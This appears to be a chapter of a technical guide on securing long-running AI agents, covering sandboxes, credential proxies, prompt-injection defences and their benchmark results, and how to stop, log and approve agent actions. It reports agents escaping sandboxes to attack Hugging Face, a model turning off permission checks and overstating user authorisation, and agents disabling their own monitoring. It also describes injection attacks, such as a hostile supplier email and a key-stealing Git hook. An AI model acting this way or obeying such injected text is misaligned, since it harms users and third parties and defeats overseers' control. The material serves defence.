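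Permissions and leftover data need the same separation. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent with the right permission can set up a sub-project and give others access to it, but it can't grant a permission it doesn't hold or exceed its own resource limit. Agents that build test environments use different accounts from the agents that take the tests. DeepSeek also removes files left over from building the environments, because they might contain the answers.

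Separate sandboxes may still rely on the same package store, log or control software. At the design-software company Figma, every request passes through an outer network layer and the software that manages the agents before it reaches a sandbox, according to QCon AI's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Figma engineer Pratik Agarwal. Each layer is responsible for part of the security, so a flaw in a shared layer can undo the separation between sandboxes.

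### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured the models' hacking skills and ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages, and the agents found a way to communicate through it.

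METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

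Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for this investigation. They had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

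The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. At OpenAI, they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

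OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company is moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that one compromised program or supporting service can't by itself provide access to the internet or to other internal networks. It tests these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks and now requires monitoring when it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

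A stronger kernel boundary around each agent would probably not have been enough, because the sandboxes still depended on a shared service. Operators should treat such a service as part of the isolation system. A package store that serves thousands of agents needs separate access for each group, no general route to the internet and tier-0 protection.

The incident gives little indication of how often customers' agents would behave this way. In a later version of the test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But these measures don't strengthen the boundary, and agents are getting better at finding flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

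### Keeping sandboxes ready and healthy

Each sandbox is also another component that can start late or fail. To avoid delays, many services keep a warm pool of sandboxes started in advance. Figma reports that warm pools cut the time it takes to supply a sandbox by 90%. It also says that health checks and recovery helped raise availability from 99% to 99.95%. If availability here means the share of time that sandboxes were available, downtime fell by 95%.

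These figures come from the abstract of a talk due in mid-December 2026. QCon AI's page doesn't give the original latency, the period covered or the definition of availability, and it doesn't separate the effect of health checks from that of other changes. The improvement is large enough to suggest that managing sandboxes well matters, but other companies might not get the same result.

A warm pool has to keep up with demand. If users request five sandboxes a second and each takes 30 seconds to prepare, the service must be preparing about 150 at any moment, plus spares for busy periods. Sudden bursts are harder to cover. A single DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and keeping that many ready would waste a lot of memory between jobs.

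Faster starts are an alternative to larger pools. Huici says Unikraft's microVMs start in about 10 milliseconds, so customers can turn them off whenever they are idle, though Huici calls the comparison with other systems illustrative. Starting the machine may be only part of the wait, because a sandbox often has to load software packages and data before it can do useful work (*Readie*, 2026). *Readie* shortens this step with snapshots that already have common packages in memory.

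Reusing a sandbox is faster still, but it can weaken isolation. DeepSeek runs short, self-contained jobs in containers it has already started, then tries to clean up after each job. It rates this method's isolation as the lowest on its platform. A service with many customers should give each sandbox to only one customer and destroy it afterwards, because a failed clean-up could leave that customer's files for the next.

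Health checks help a service avoid faulty machines and replace failed sandboxes. DeepSeek regularly checks its servers and places each new sandbox on the least busy of a few randomly chosen healthy servers. That server can still reject the sandbox if it has run out of capacity since the last check. Once a sandbox is running, the platform marks it as failed if its connection closes.

The service then has to give the agent a replacement sandbox. In *Temporal Sandbox Orchestration Harness* (Chavis and Richter, 2026), the agent's conversation survives in Temporal's durable workflow, while separate software creates a new sandbox and restores the saved files. The same software shuts down sandboxes when a run ends, so the customer doesn't pay for forgotten ones. Temporal offers this as sample code, which each company has to adapt and test.

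Automatic clean-up can also remove a sandbox that is still in use, as it did during durden's data import. Temporal's example suspends a sandbox if no command arrives for 30 seconds, but a data import might run for hours without a new command. A service should check for running programs before it suspends or deletes a sandbox.

A sandbox with a missing package or an expired login can also respond normally, like the incomplete environments at Cursor. A useful health check therefore runs a small task with a known answer, using the same tools and logins the agent will need.

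## Protecting credentials and resisting hostile text

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, but an agent also needs accounts on other systems. Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent, needs them to email suppliers and place orders. Anyone who can influence its decisions can use those accounts without breaking out of the sandbox.

Outsiders can influence an agent because a model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. An ordinary purchasing program copies the number in the price field and ignores the rest of the email, but an agent's harness gives the model the whole email along with the manager's instructions. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos* that models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. If a supplier's email asks for the other suppliers' quotes, the model may send them.

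### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone tricks into doing something they lack permission to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six national cyber agencies, gives the example of an agent that approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. The table lists each stage of the attack with a matching control, and most of the controls come from the same guidance.

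| What happens | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch | Access to only what each task needs, with regular reviews |
| Other agents start to rely on its output without checking it | Checks on what one agent passes to another |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the use of the agent's privileges | Separate, smaller permissions for each tool |
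| The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments | A permission check on every request, and a person's approval for large payments |
| The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection | Logs that also record where each request came from |

The attacker does not need a stolen password because the agent already has valid permission for every action. A system that checks only the agent's identity will therefore allow all of these actions.

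The scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have produced simpler versions of it. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies in which researchers tried impersonation, social engineering and other attacks on agents. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, giving them access they should not have had. Newer models are not always harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

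### Keeping tokens away from the agent's code

An attacker who steals a credential can do more than an attacker who misleads the agent, because a stolen token may work from anywhere and after the run has ended. In Anthropic's original single-container design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

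Telling the model to keep a secret is not enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that adjusted its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret they held. The only defence that worked was ordinary software that checked each reply before delivering it, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

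Anthropic's remedy is to keep tokens where the agent's code can't reach them. Suppose the stock-ordering agent places its order through a tool that needs the factory's purchasing account:

1. When the factory connects the account, the service stores its access token in a vault outside the sandbox.
2. The model asks to use the ordering tool. Its request contains the part, the quantity and the supplier, but no credential.
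3. The request goes to a proxy, a program that relays requests, along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault.
5. The proxy calls the purchasing system with that credential and returns the result.

The harness never receives the purchasing credential either, so a bug that exposed the harness's memory would not reveal it.

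Git needs a different arrangement because the agent runs Git commands inside the sandbox. While setting up the sandbox, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to copy the code and configure the connection. The agent can then download and upload changes without handling the token. Anthropic's account doesn't explain what stops code in the sandbox from reading the token from Git's settings, where a simple setup would leave it. A cautious operator could send Git traffic through a proxy that adds the token outside the sandbox.

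The session token is also a credential, so the proxy should restrict what the token can do. *From tool-calling to true autonomy* (Damiba, 2026) describes how FurtherAI does this for an assistant used by insurers. The assistant reads brokers' emails and attachments from unknown senders, so FurtherAI assumes that any document may contain an attack. The assistant's sandbox holds no passwords or database keys. For each turn, FurtherAI's servers issue a token that names one customer organisation, one sandbox and a list of permitted tools. Before answering a call, the servers verify the token and check that the turn is still in progress, so the token stops working when the turn ends.

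A hijacked assistant could still request anything those tools expose about that one customer. But it couldn't switch to another customer, and a token copied to the attacker's computer would soon stop working.

### Why narrow tokens are a weaker remedy

A simpler fix would be to leave the token in the sandbox but narrow its scope, so that it permits fewer things. Anthropic objects that this assumes Claude can't do certain things with a limited token, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve.

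Suppose a token can only edit one project's code, but the company's build system runs that code automatically, using credentials for the live website. A capable agent could change a build script and act through those credentials. Whoever chose the token's scope overlooked this indirect access. Loder's chain of control creates the same kind of indirect access in a company directory.

Narrow scopes are still necessary, because a vault prevents theft but not misuse. If the stock-ordering agent follows instructions in a hostile email to buy $40,000 of unwanted parts, the proxy will attach a valid credential to the order. A spending limit in the proxy or the purchasing account would block the order. Hempel and colleagues similarly argue that a sandbox determines where someone can stop an agent's actions, but not which actions to stop.

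### Whose permissions an agent should use

The cyber agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. If ten agents share a key and an attacker hijacks one, the logs may not show which agent acted, and the company has to cut off all ten.

A separate identity doesn't determine what an agent may do for a particular person. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security patches can write to files across the company's devices. An insider outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider's do not.

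One solution is for each run to inherit the permissions of the person who started it, within limits set for the agent and the task. If P is a set of permitted actions, the rule is

P(run) = P(agent) ∩ P(person) ∩ P(task)

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. The insider can't delete firewall logs, so a run the insider starts can't either. An administrator can delete them, but a run the administrator starts can't if its task covers only patches.

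Inheritance offers less protection when the hostile request comes from a document. If the procurement manager starts the stock-ordering agent, a hostile email from a supplier can cause the agent to misuse any of the manager's permissions that the agent and the task also allow. The rule also doesn't cover runs that no person starts, such as Stock Replenisher's, so the company has to decide in advance whose authority such a run uses and who is responsible for the result.

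An agent can inherit a person's permissions without receiving their password. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition has asked NIST to support ways for agents to prove that a particular person authorised them for a limited task. The coalition also wants records that separate what the person intended from what the agent did. Such records would have helped in the procurement scenario, where the logs showed only the agent.

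Delegation is harder to secure when agents start other agents. The cyber agencies advise against letting an agent change its own privileges, and say that any authority it passes on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 shows why permissions have to be enforced outside the agent. The model occasionally started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. It also got around broken permission controls, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic saw these behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and they were aimed at finishing the user's task. A proxy that checks every call would apply the same limits to a sub-agent however the model started it.

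### Permissions that expire or go stale

A short-lived token suits a ten-minute turn, but the stock order takes 23 days. A one-hour token issued on Monday will have expired by the time the manager approves the price on Wednesday. It is safer for the run to hold no token while it waits and to receive a new one each time it resumes than to hold one that lasts a month. The vault can keep any long-lived credential it needs to obtain new tokens.

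Hostile code in the sandbox can use a token as soon as it finds one, even if the token is short-lived. Expiry limits later use, and tying the token to one sandbox limits use from elsewhere.

A stale permission is harder to notice than an expired token because no request fails. The cyber agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. In their example, a support-ticket agent keeps using saved decisions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component. The attacker can then reach account functions that should require a new check on each request.

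Replay can cause the same problem without an attacker. Suppose the history records on Monday that supplier B is approved, and on Wednesday the company suspends supplier B for suspected fraud. If the agent's worker then crashes, a new worker that replays the history on Thursday will still find supplier B listed as approved.

The proxy should therefore check permissions at the time of each outside call. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation for every request at a central decision point. When a person approves an order, the system should record the supplier, part, quantity, maximum price and expiry date, rather than just "approved", and the proxy should compare the actual order with those details. If the manager who approved the order has since left the company, it should go to someone else for approval.

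Checking every request also means that urgent work stops whenever the central service is down, because a fail-safe design makes the agent wait.

### Hostile text that comes back

Suppose an emailed quote from supplier C contains a hidden instruction to send delivery details to an outside address. The model does not follow the instruction on the first call, but the harness writes the email to the session log. The harness may then include the email in the next model call, and again in the call after the manager's reply. If the worker crashes, durable execution replays the log and restores the hidden instruction along with the quotes.

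| Where the text is | When it can return | How to remove its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | In any model call that includes the entry, before or after a crash | Keep the entry for investigators but leave it out of the model's context |
| Summary of earlier work | In every later call that uses the summary | Write a new summary from the log without the entry |
| Long-term memory | In later runs, including unrelated tasks | Delete the memory and anything based on it |
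| Files in a checkpoint | Whenever the service restores the machine | Restore an earlier checkpoint or build a new machine |

Summaries are especially risky because they can omit the source of a statement. "Supplier C asks us to send delivery details to this address" may be shortened to "send delivery details to this address", which looks like the manager's instruction. The harness should keep a source label on each item, so that an engineer who finds one hostile email can also find everything derived from it.

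In Anthropic's design, the harness can transform log entries before passing them to the model, so it can leave out a hostile entry while keeping it in the log as evidence. If the model has already made decisions based on that entry, the run also has to return to a point before those decisions, while keeping a record of any outside actions taken since then.

An attack can also persist as a file. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent reads a software guide that contains an instruction to install a hook, a script that Git runs before saving a new version of the code. Developers often install hooks, so the instruction looks normal. At the next save, the hook tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. Clearing the conversation would not remove the hook, and if the service takes a snapshot of the machine before that save, every machine restored from the snapshot will contain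 it.

A single-attempt success rate can understate the risk to an agent that keeps an email in its context for three weeks, because repeated exposure gives an attack more chances. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and over 99% within 100, so some cases must have been much more resistant than others. Reading the same email ten times is also a weaker test than facing ten attempts by an attacker.

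Defences for long-term memory have been tested less thoroughly. *The Price of Safety* (2026) finds that most papers on the subject report how many attacks a defence stops but not its full effect on normal work, such as how often it rejects a harmless memory. That effect can be large. In an earlier test of defences against prompt injection, a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

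### How well models and filters resist injection

Researchers usually report a defence's attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, along with the share of user tasks the agent completes. Task completion matters because a defence that blocks every action would stop all attacks but also prevent the agent from completing any tasks.

The attack success rate depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

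Models have since become much more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Opus 5, released in mid-2026. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside injection test. Anthropic reported all of these results itself. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

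Training can also make attacks more expensive. The method in *SecPO* (2026) raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. That increase might discourage someone who attacks thousands of ordinary users, but not someone who wants a company's administrator account.

A completed task is poor evidence that no attack succeeded. The agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded in one of the *SecPO* tests. In one case, a project's instructions told the agent to write and run an extra piece of insecure code, and the agent did so while making the repair the user wanted.

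Filters that search for hostile text can prevent an agent from completing normal tasks, even when it uses a strong model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a detector called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The detector reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of normal tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

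Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the user's task leaves the choice of action open. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, they succeeded in 66.7% of open tasks and 13.9% of fully specified ones. An instruction like "do whatever the supplier needs to complete the order" is therefore riskier than "order 500 of this part for no more than $4,200".

### Separating untrusted data from the choice of actions

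A system can also prevent the text an agent reads from determining which actions the agent takes. CaMeL does this with two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program before the task begins. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material, and its output can't change the program's sequence of actions.

For the stock order, the planner might write a program that collects three quotes, extracts the prices, picks the lowest and asks the manager. The quarantined model would read the emails and fill in the prices. A hostile email couldn't make the program forward the quotes to a stranger, because the program has no step that does so. It could still give a false price and win the order, so separation protects the choice of actions better than it protects the data.

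CaMeL stops most attacks, but the agent completes far fewer tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences using GPT-4o mini and newly generated attacks. Without a defence, 45% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 70% of its tasks under attack. With CaMeL, 5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 32.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, a less restrictive defence, let through 12.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 75% of its tasks.

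The drawback is largely that the agent must plan before it reads anything. If a supplier replies that a part is discontinued and suggests two replacements, a fixed program may have no step for comparing them. Long-running agents often encounter unexpected replies like this.

Two other approaches relax or simplify the separation. Progent limits which tools an agent can call, using rules that a model writes for the task and can revise as it proceeds. CapLite is meant for small models and doesn't ask them to write security rules. *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and CapLite let through none. The two completed about the same share of tasks, but CaMeL cost 5.5 times as much. Progent completed 40.6% of tasks under attack, versus about 29% for CapLite, but let through 676 attacks.

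*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks tailored to the Progent defense succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, task completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in a simulated workplace chat and from 56.3% to 28.5% in office tasks, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The attack may simply have been weak, according to the paper.

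### Holding actions until their effects are clear

The malicious hook shows why an action is hard to judge as soon as the agent proposes it. A monitor that blocks every hook suggested by an outside document breaks many legitimate installations, but one that allows them may detect the theft too late. Kairos, Hempel and colleagues' system, delays the decision.

Kairos runs the agent in a microVM and routes every file change and network request through a monitor outside it. The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. The monitor releases an action immediately if the policy clearly allows it. If the policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, the monitor can apply a file change to a private copy or hold an outgoing request while the agent continues. A second model or a person later decides whether to apply the change to the real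 files or send the request.

In the hook example, the monitor puts the new file in the private copy. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send out the key, but the policy blocks the transfer. The attempt gives the second model evidence that the hook is malicious, so the model discards the hook.

The table compares Kairos with other defences. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and office work, AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo adapts its attacks to the defence. The completion figures are for tasks without an attack.

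| Defence | Test and model | Attack success, without → with defence | Tasks completed, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| Kairos | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| Injection detector | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 0.9% | 53.3% → 0.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 31.2% | 53.3% → 63.3% |
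| Kairos | AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |
| Progent | AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |

Progent did about as well as Kairos on AutoDojo but completed almost no tasks on AgentDyn, so how much a defence interferes with useful work depends heavily on how predictable that work is. Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos themselves but took the other AgentDyn and AutoDojo figures from those benchmarks' creators, so small differences may not mean much.

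Much of Kairos's advantage comes from delaying the decision. When the monitor refused everything the policy couldn't settle, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of normal tasks. Kairos increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 17.7% in normal runs, whereas the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL nearly tripled it.

Long runs are harder for Kairos because later steps may depend on an action it is holding. It completed 37.1% of AgentDyn tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The stock-ordering agent couldn't track a delivery while its order was held, because it needs the supplier's real order number to do so.

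The second model has to read some of the hostile text to make its decision, so an attacker can try to persuade it too. Most of the policy's protection comes from tracing each value, such as a bank account number, to a trusted source, but the tracing fails if the agent disguises the value. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, which made the document's instructions look authorised.

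### What this means for agents with tier-0 privileges

None of these defences guarantees protection against injection while maintaining normal performance on open-ended work. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Mid-2026 models are much better than those in most of the academic tests, but an attacker who wants control of a company's directory can try many times and needs only one success. Even CaMeL failed in 20 of 13,935 attacks, or about one in 700, and sending 700 emails costs very little.

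These results are another reason not to give tier-0 permissions to agents that read outside text. For example, an agent that handles password resets could read each request and return only an account name and a request type. Ordinary software would then reject requests for administrators' accounts, confirm the person's identity through a separate channel and carry out the reset with a credential that the agent never receives. A hostile message could still make the agent return the wrong account name, but the identity check would stop the reset.

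Changes to a tier-0 system itself still need human approval, as Weinert recommends, and ordinary software rather than the agent should show the reviewer each change. This is slower than letting the agent act alone, and a tired reviewer may still approve a bad change. But tier-0 systems control every other account, so even a 2% success rate for attackers is too high to rely on the model.

The vault and proxy need tier-0 protection, like the rest of the platform. Operators should administer them separately from the agents and test what happens when either one fails. They are also a good place to cut off a hijacked agent. Once the proxy rejects the agent's session token, the agent can keep running in its sandbox but can no longer act through the accounts whose credentials are in the vault.

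## Watching, stopping and updating a running agent

Tier-0 practice aims to keep a service up, but an operator who cuts off a hijacked agent deliberately makes it unavailable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise that an agent should, by default, stop and refer to a person whenever it is uncertain, so an agent that follows this advice will often be idle.

The operator can meet both demands if the platform stays up while individual runs stop. A run can stop safely only if the platform is working, because the platform saves the run's state, delivers its question to a person and accepts the command to cancel. If Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent, receives a quote that looks wrong, it should ask the procurement manager and wait. That wait shouldn't count as downtime, but the operator should count such stops separately, because an agent that asked about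 everything would have perfect availability and do little useful work.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the stock-ordering agent halts and nobody notices, the factory runs out of parts, so a safe stop needs a fallback, such as an alert to a buyer who can order by hand. The agencies also recommend graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail. It could stop placing orders, for example, but keep tracking deliveries already on their way.

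### Why killing the process does not stop a durable run

If an operator kills the agent's process, a durable execution service treats this as a crash and resumes the run on another worker. The operator has to end the run through the service instead.

Temporal's *Cancellation* describes two ways to stop a running workflow. A cancellation request lets the workflow code clean up before it stops, for example by releasing money it has reserved. Termination ends the run at once without any cleanup, so Temporal recommends it only for stuck runs. Neither method reliably interrupts a step in progress. According to an answer in the Temporal forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server doesn't notify workers of a termination. A worker that is about to submit a stock order may therefore submit it after the run has officially ended.

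Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks with small programs in place of models and recorded when each action took effect. In all six, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In a further test on Temporal, a step that sent heartbeats (regular signals that it is still working) received the cancellation and took no action, but the same step without heartbeats completed its action. Developers should therefore add heartbeats to long steps, although a heartbeat can't recall a request already sent.

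Cancelling work on another system is no more certain. *Airlock* notes that under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol agents use to give one another tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. This is reasonable, since the remote system may already be unable to stop the work, but it means an operator can't assume that cancelled work has stopped.

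### What a full stop has to do

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a run that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the run, gets a confirmation, revokes the run's token and sees its process exit. A remote worker then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed action.

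A full stop has to close all such routes:

1. Cancel the workflow and its timers, schedules and retries. Before doing so, disable anything that reacts to the agent's absence. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a task that starts when a regular signal from the agent stops arriving. Open approval requests must go too, or a manager who clicks "approve" the next day might restart the order.
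2. Halt the sub-agents. In Temporal, a setting determines whether a child workflow ends with its parent, receives a cancellation request or hears nothing, as *Parent and child workflow close policy* explains. Ma says that a sub-agent at Cursor may outlive the agent that started it, so the platform needs its own list of sub-agents.
3. Revoke the run's credentials, including any that sub-agents or scheduled jobs obtained through it.
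4. Settle unfinished external actions. For each one, ask the outside system what happened, then decide whether to accept, cancel or compensate.
5. Preserve the log, and a snapshot of the machine if an attack is possible, before automatic clean-up deletes them.

If the operator suspects a hijacking, they should revoke the agent's credentials first, because the proxy can then refuse its requests while the cancellation is still spreading. Step 4 still requires access to the supplier's system, so the operator should use a separate account that can look up and cancel orders but not place them.

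Zhu and Wang ran 17 scripted tests with simulated services. Cancelling a run was not enough to stop an action that was already scheduled, and neither was retiring the run's authority in a central register. The action failed only when the service that would have carried it out also blocked it. The tests illustrate the logic well but can't show how real suppliers behave. If a supplier offers no way to check or refuse an action, the outcome is unknown, so Zhu and Wang's system reports one of three results: stopped, still active or indeterminate. It never changes "indeterminate" to "stopped" just because time has passed. An operator's stop button should likewise report when it can't confirm that the agent has stopped.

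A sub-agent may also be working for a second run that nobody wants to stop. Zhu and Wang's method lets the sub-agent continue, but only under the second run's authority.

Cutting the power is a poor substitute for these steps. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that it may corrupt the logs and does not undo the agent's external effects.

If the operator later lets the agent continue, the model needs an accurate account of the interruption. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends different messages for a tool that never ran and one that didn't finish. Without a message, the model has no record of what happened to the tool call and could repeat an order that already went through.

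### What to record, and who may write it

An article from Platform Engineering imagines an engineer whose agent has just sent a customer the wrong email. The engineer needs to know what the agent had read, which versions of the model and prompt were active, which tools it called and what they returned. For the stock-ordering agent, the log should also hold each approval, each change of permissions and the supplier's order numbers. The company will need the same record for any incident report with a legal deadline.

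The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitors to check an agent's reports against system logs. One monitor could compare the log with the supplier's invoices each week, because agents often report success after repeating an action, as they did in Li's tests.

An agent that can write to its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did. It might do this because an attacker instructed it to, or to free disk space. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments with no write access to logs, and holding any log-deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

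The harness and the proxy should write the log to storage that the sandbox can't reach. The agent can still add false statements to the log through its messages, but it can't change the tool results recorded beside them. The log also needs limits on who can read it, because it contains every supplier's prices.

### How healthy servers can hide a failing agent

Ordinary monitoring measures whether servers respond, how quickly, and how often they return errors, all of which can look normal while an agent does bad work. Platform Engineering describes an agent that closed 40 support tickets with wrong answers on its first day. It was searching an index of company documents that nobody had refreshed for three days, and nothing monitored the index's age. The story is second-hand, but it matches Cursor's experience that often the only sign of a broken environment was poorer work. Ma says Cursor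 wants its agents to report missing passwords and blocked network connections themselves. This should help, but only with problems the agents recognise.

The operator should therefore also measure results. For the stock-ordering agent, useful signs of trouble include orders the manager rejects, queries from suppliers, and parts that fall below their reserve level with no order open. A small program can check the stock database for such parts without involving the agent. This check would detect an agent that chose badly, got stuck during replay or never started.

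Each run should record what it is waiting for and when that wait should end. The platform should raise an alert if that time passes, which distinguishes a stuck run from one that is waiting for the manager. A spending cap catches an agent that is doing far too much work. The Platform Engineering article mentions a faulty loop that used up a month's budget in an afternoon.

### Who decides when a person must approve

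The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that has misread an email, or is following an attacker's instructions, could decide that its actions don't need approval.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to apply the operator's decision. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows listed low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. For the stock-ordering agent, the software might block payments to unknown suppliers, allow requests for quotes, and send every order to the manager.

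The list of allowed actions matters because people who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Suppose the factory places 500 orders a year and asks for three quotes each time. If the manager had to approve quote requests as well as orders, he or she would review 2,000 requests a year instead of 500, and three quarters of them would be trivial.

Some products let an agent ask for help when its confidence is low. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Microsoft's Agent Framework as one. Low confidence is a useful extra trigger but can't replace fixed rules, because an agent that has misread an account number may still be confident.

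Asking for approval also may not pause everything else. Khan found that in all five frameworks with an approval step, another action that started alongside the request could take effect while the person was still deciding. If the agent asks the manager to approve an order and books a lorry at the same time, a rejection comes too late to prevent the booking. Temporal behaves the same way, although its documentation includes no guarantee against this.

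How often this happens depends on the model and the task. In tasks designed to expose the problem, GPT-4o combined an action that needed approval with another action in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. In more realistic customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. Both models are old, so the percentages are a weak guide to current agents. However often it happens, the harness can fix the problem by holding all of a run's external actions while an approval is pending. Khan's gate for doing this added only about a millisecond to each change.

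### Making sure the approved action is the one that happens

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that coding agents usually write the descriptions in their own approval requests. A compromised agent can describe a harmless action, get approval and then do something else. The platform should instead build the approval screen from the request it will send, showing the supplier, part number, quantity and price.

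It should then store that request. The system described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete tool call before asking for approval and later executes the saved copy. The model doesn't have to write the order again, so it can't change the quantity by mistake.

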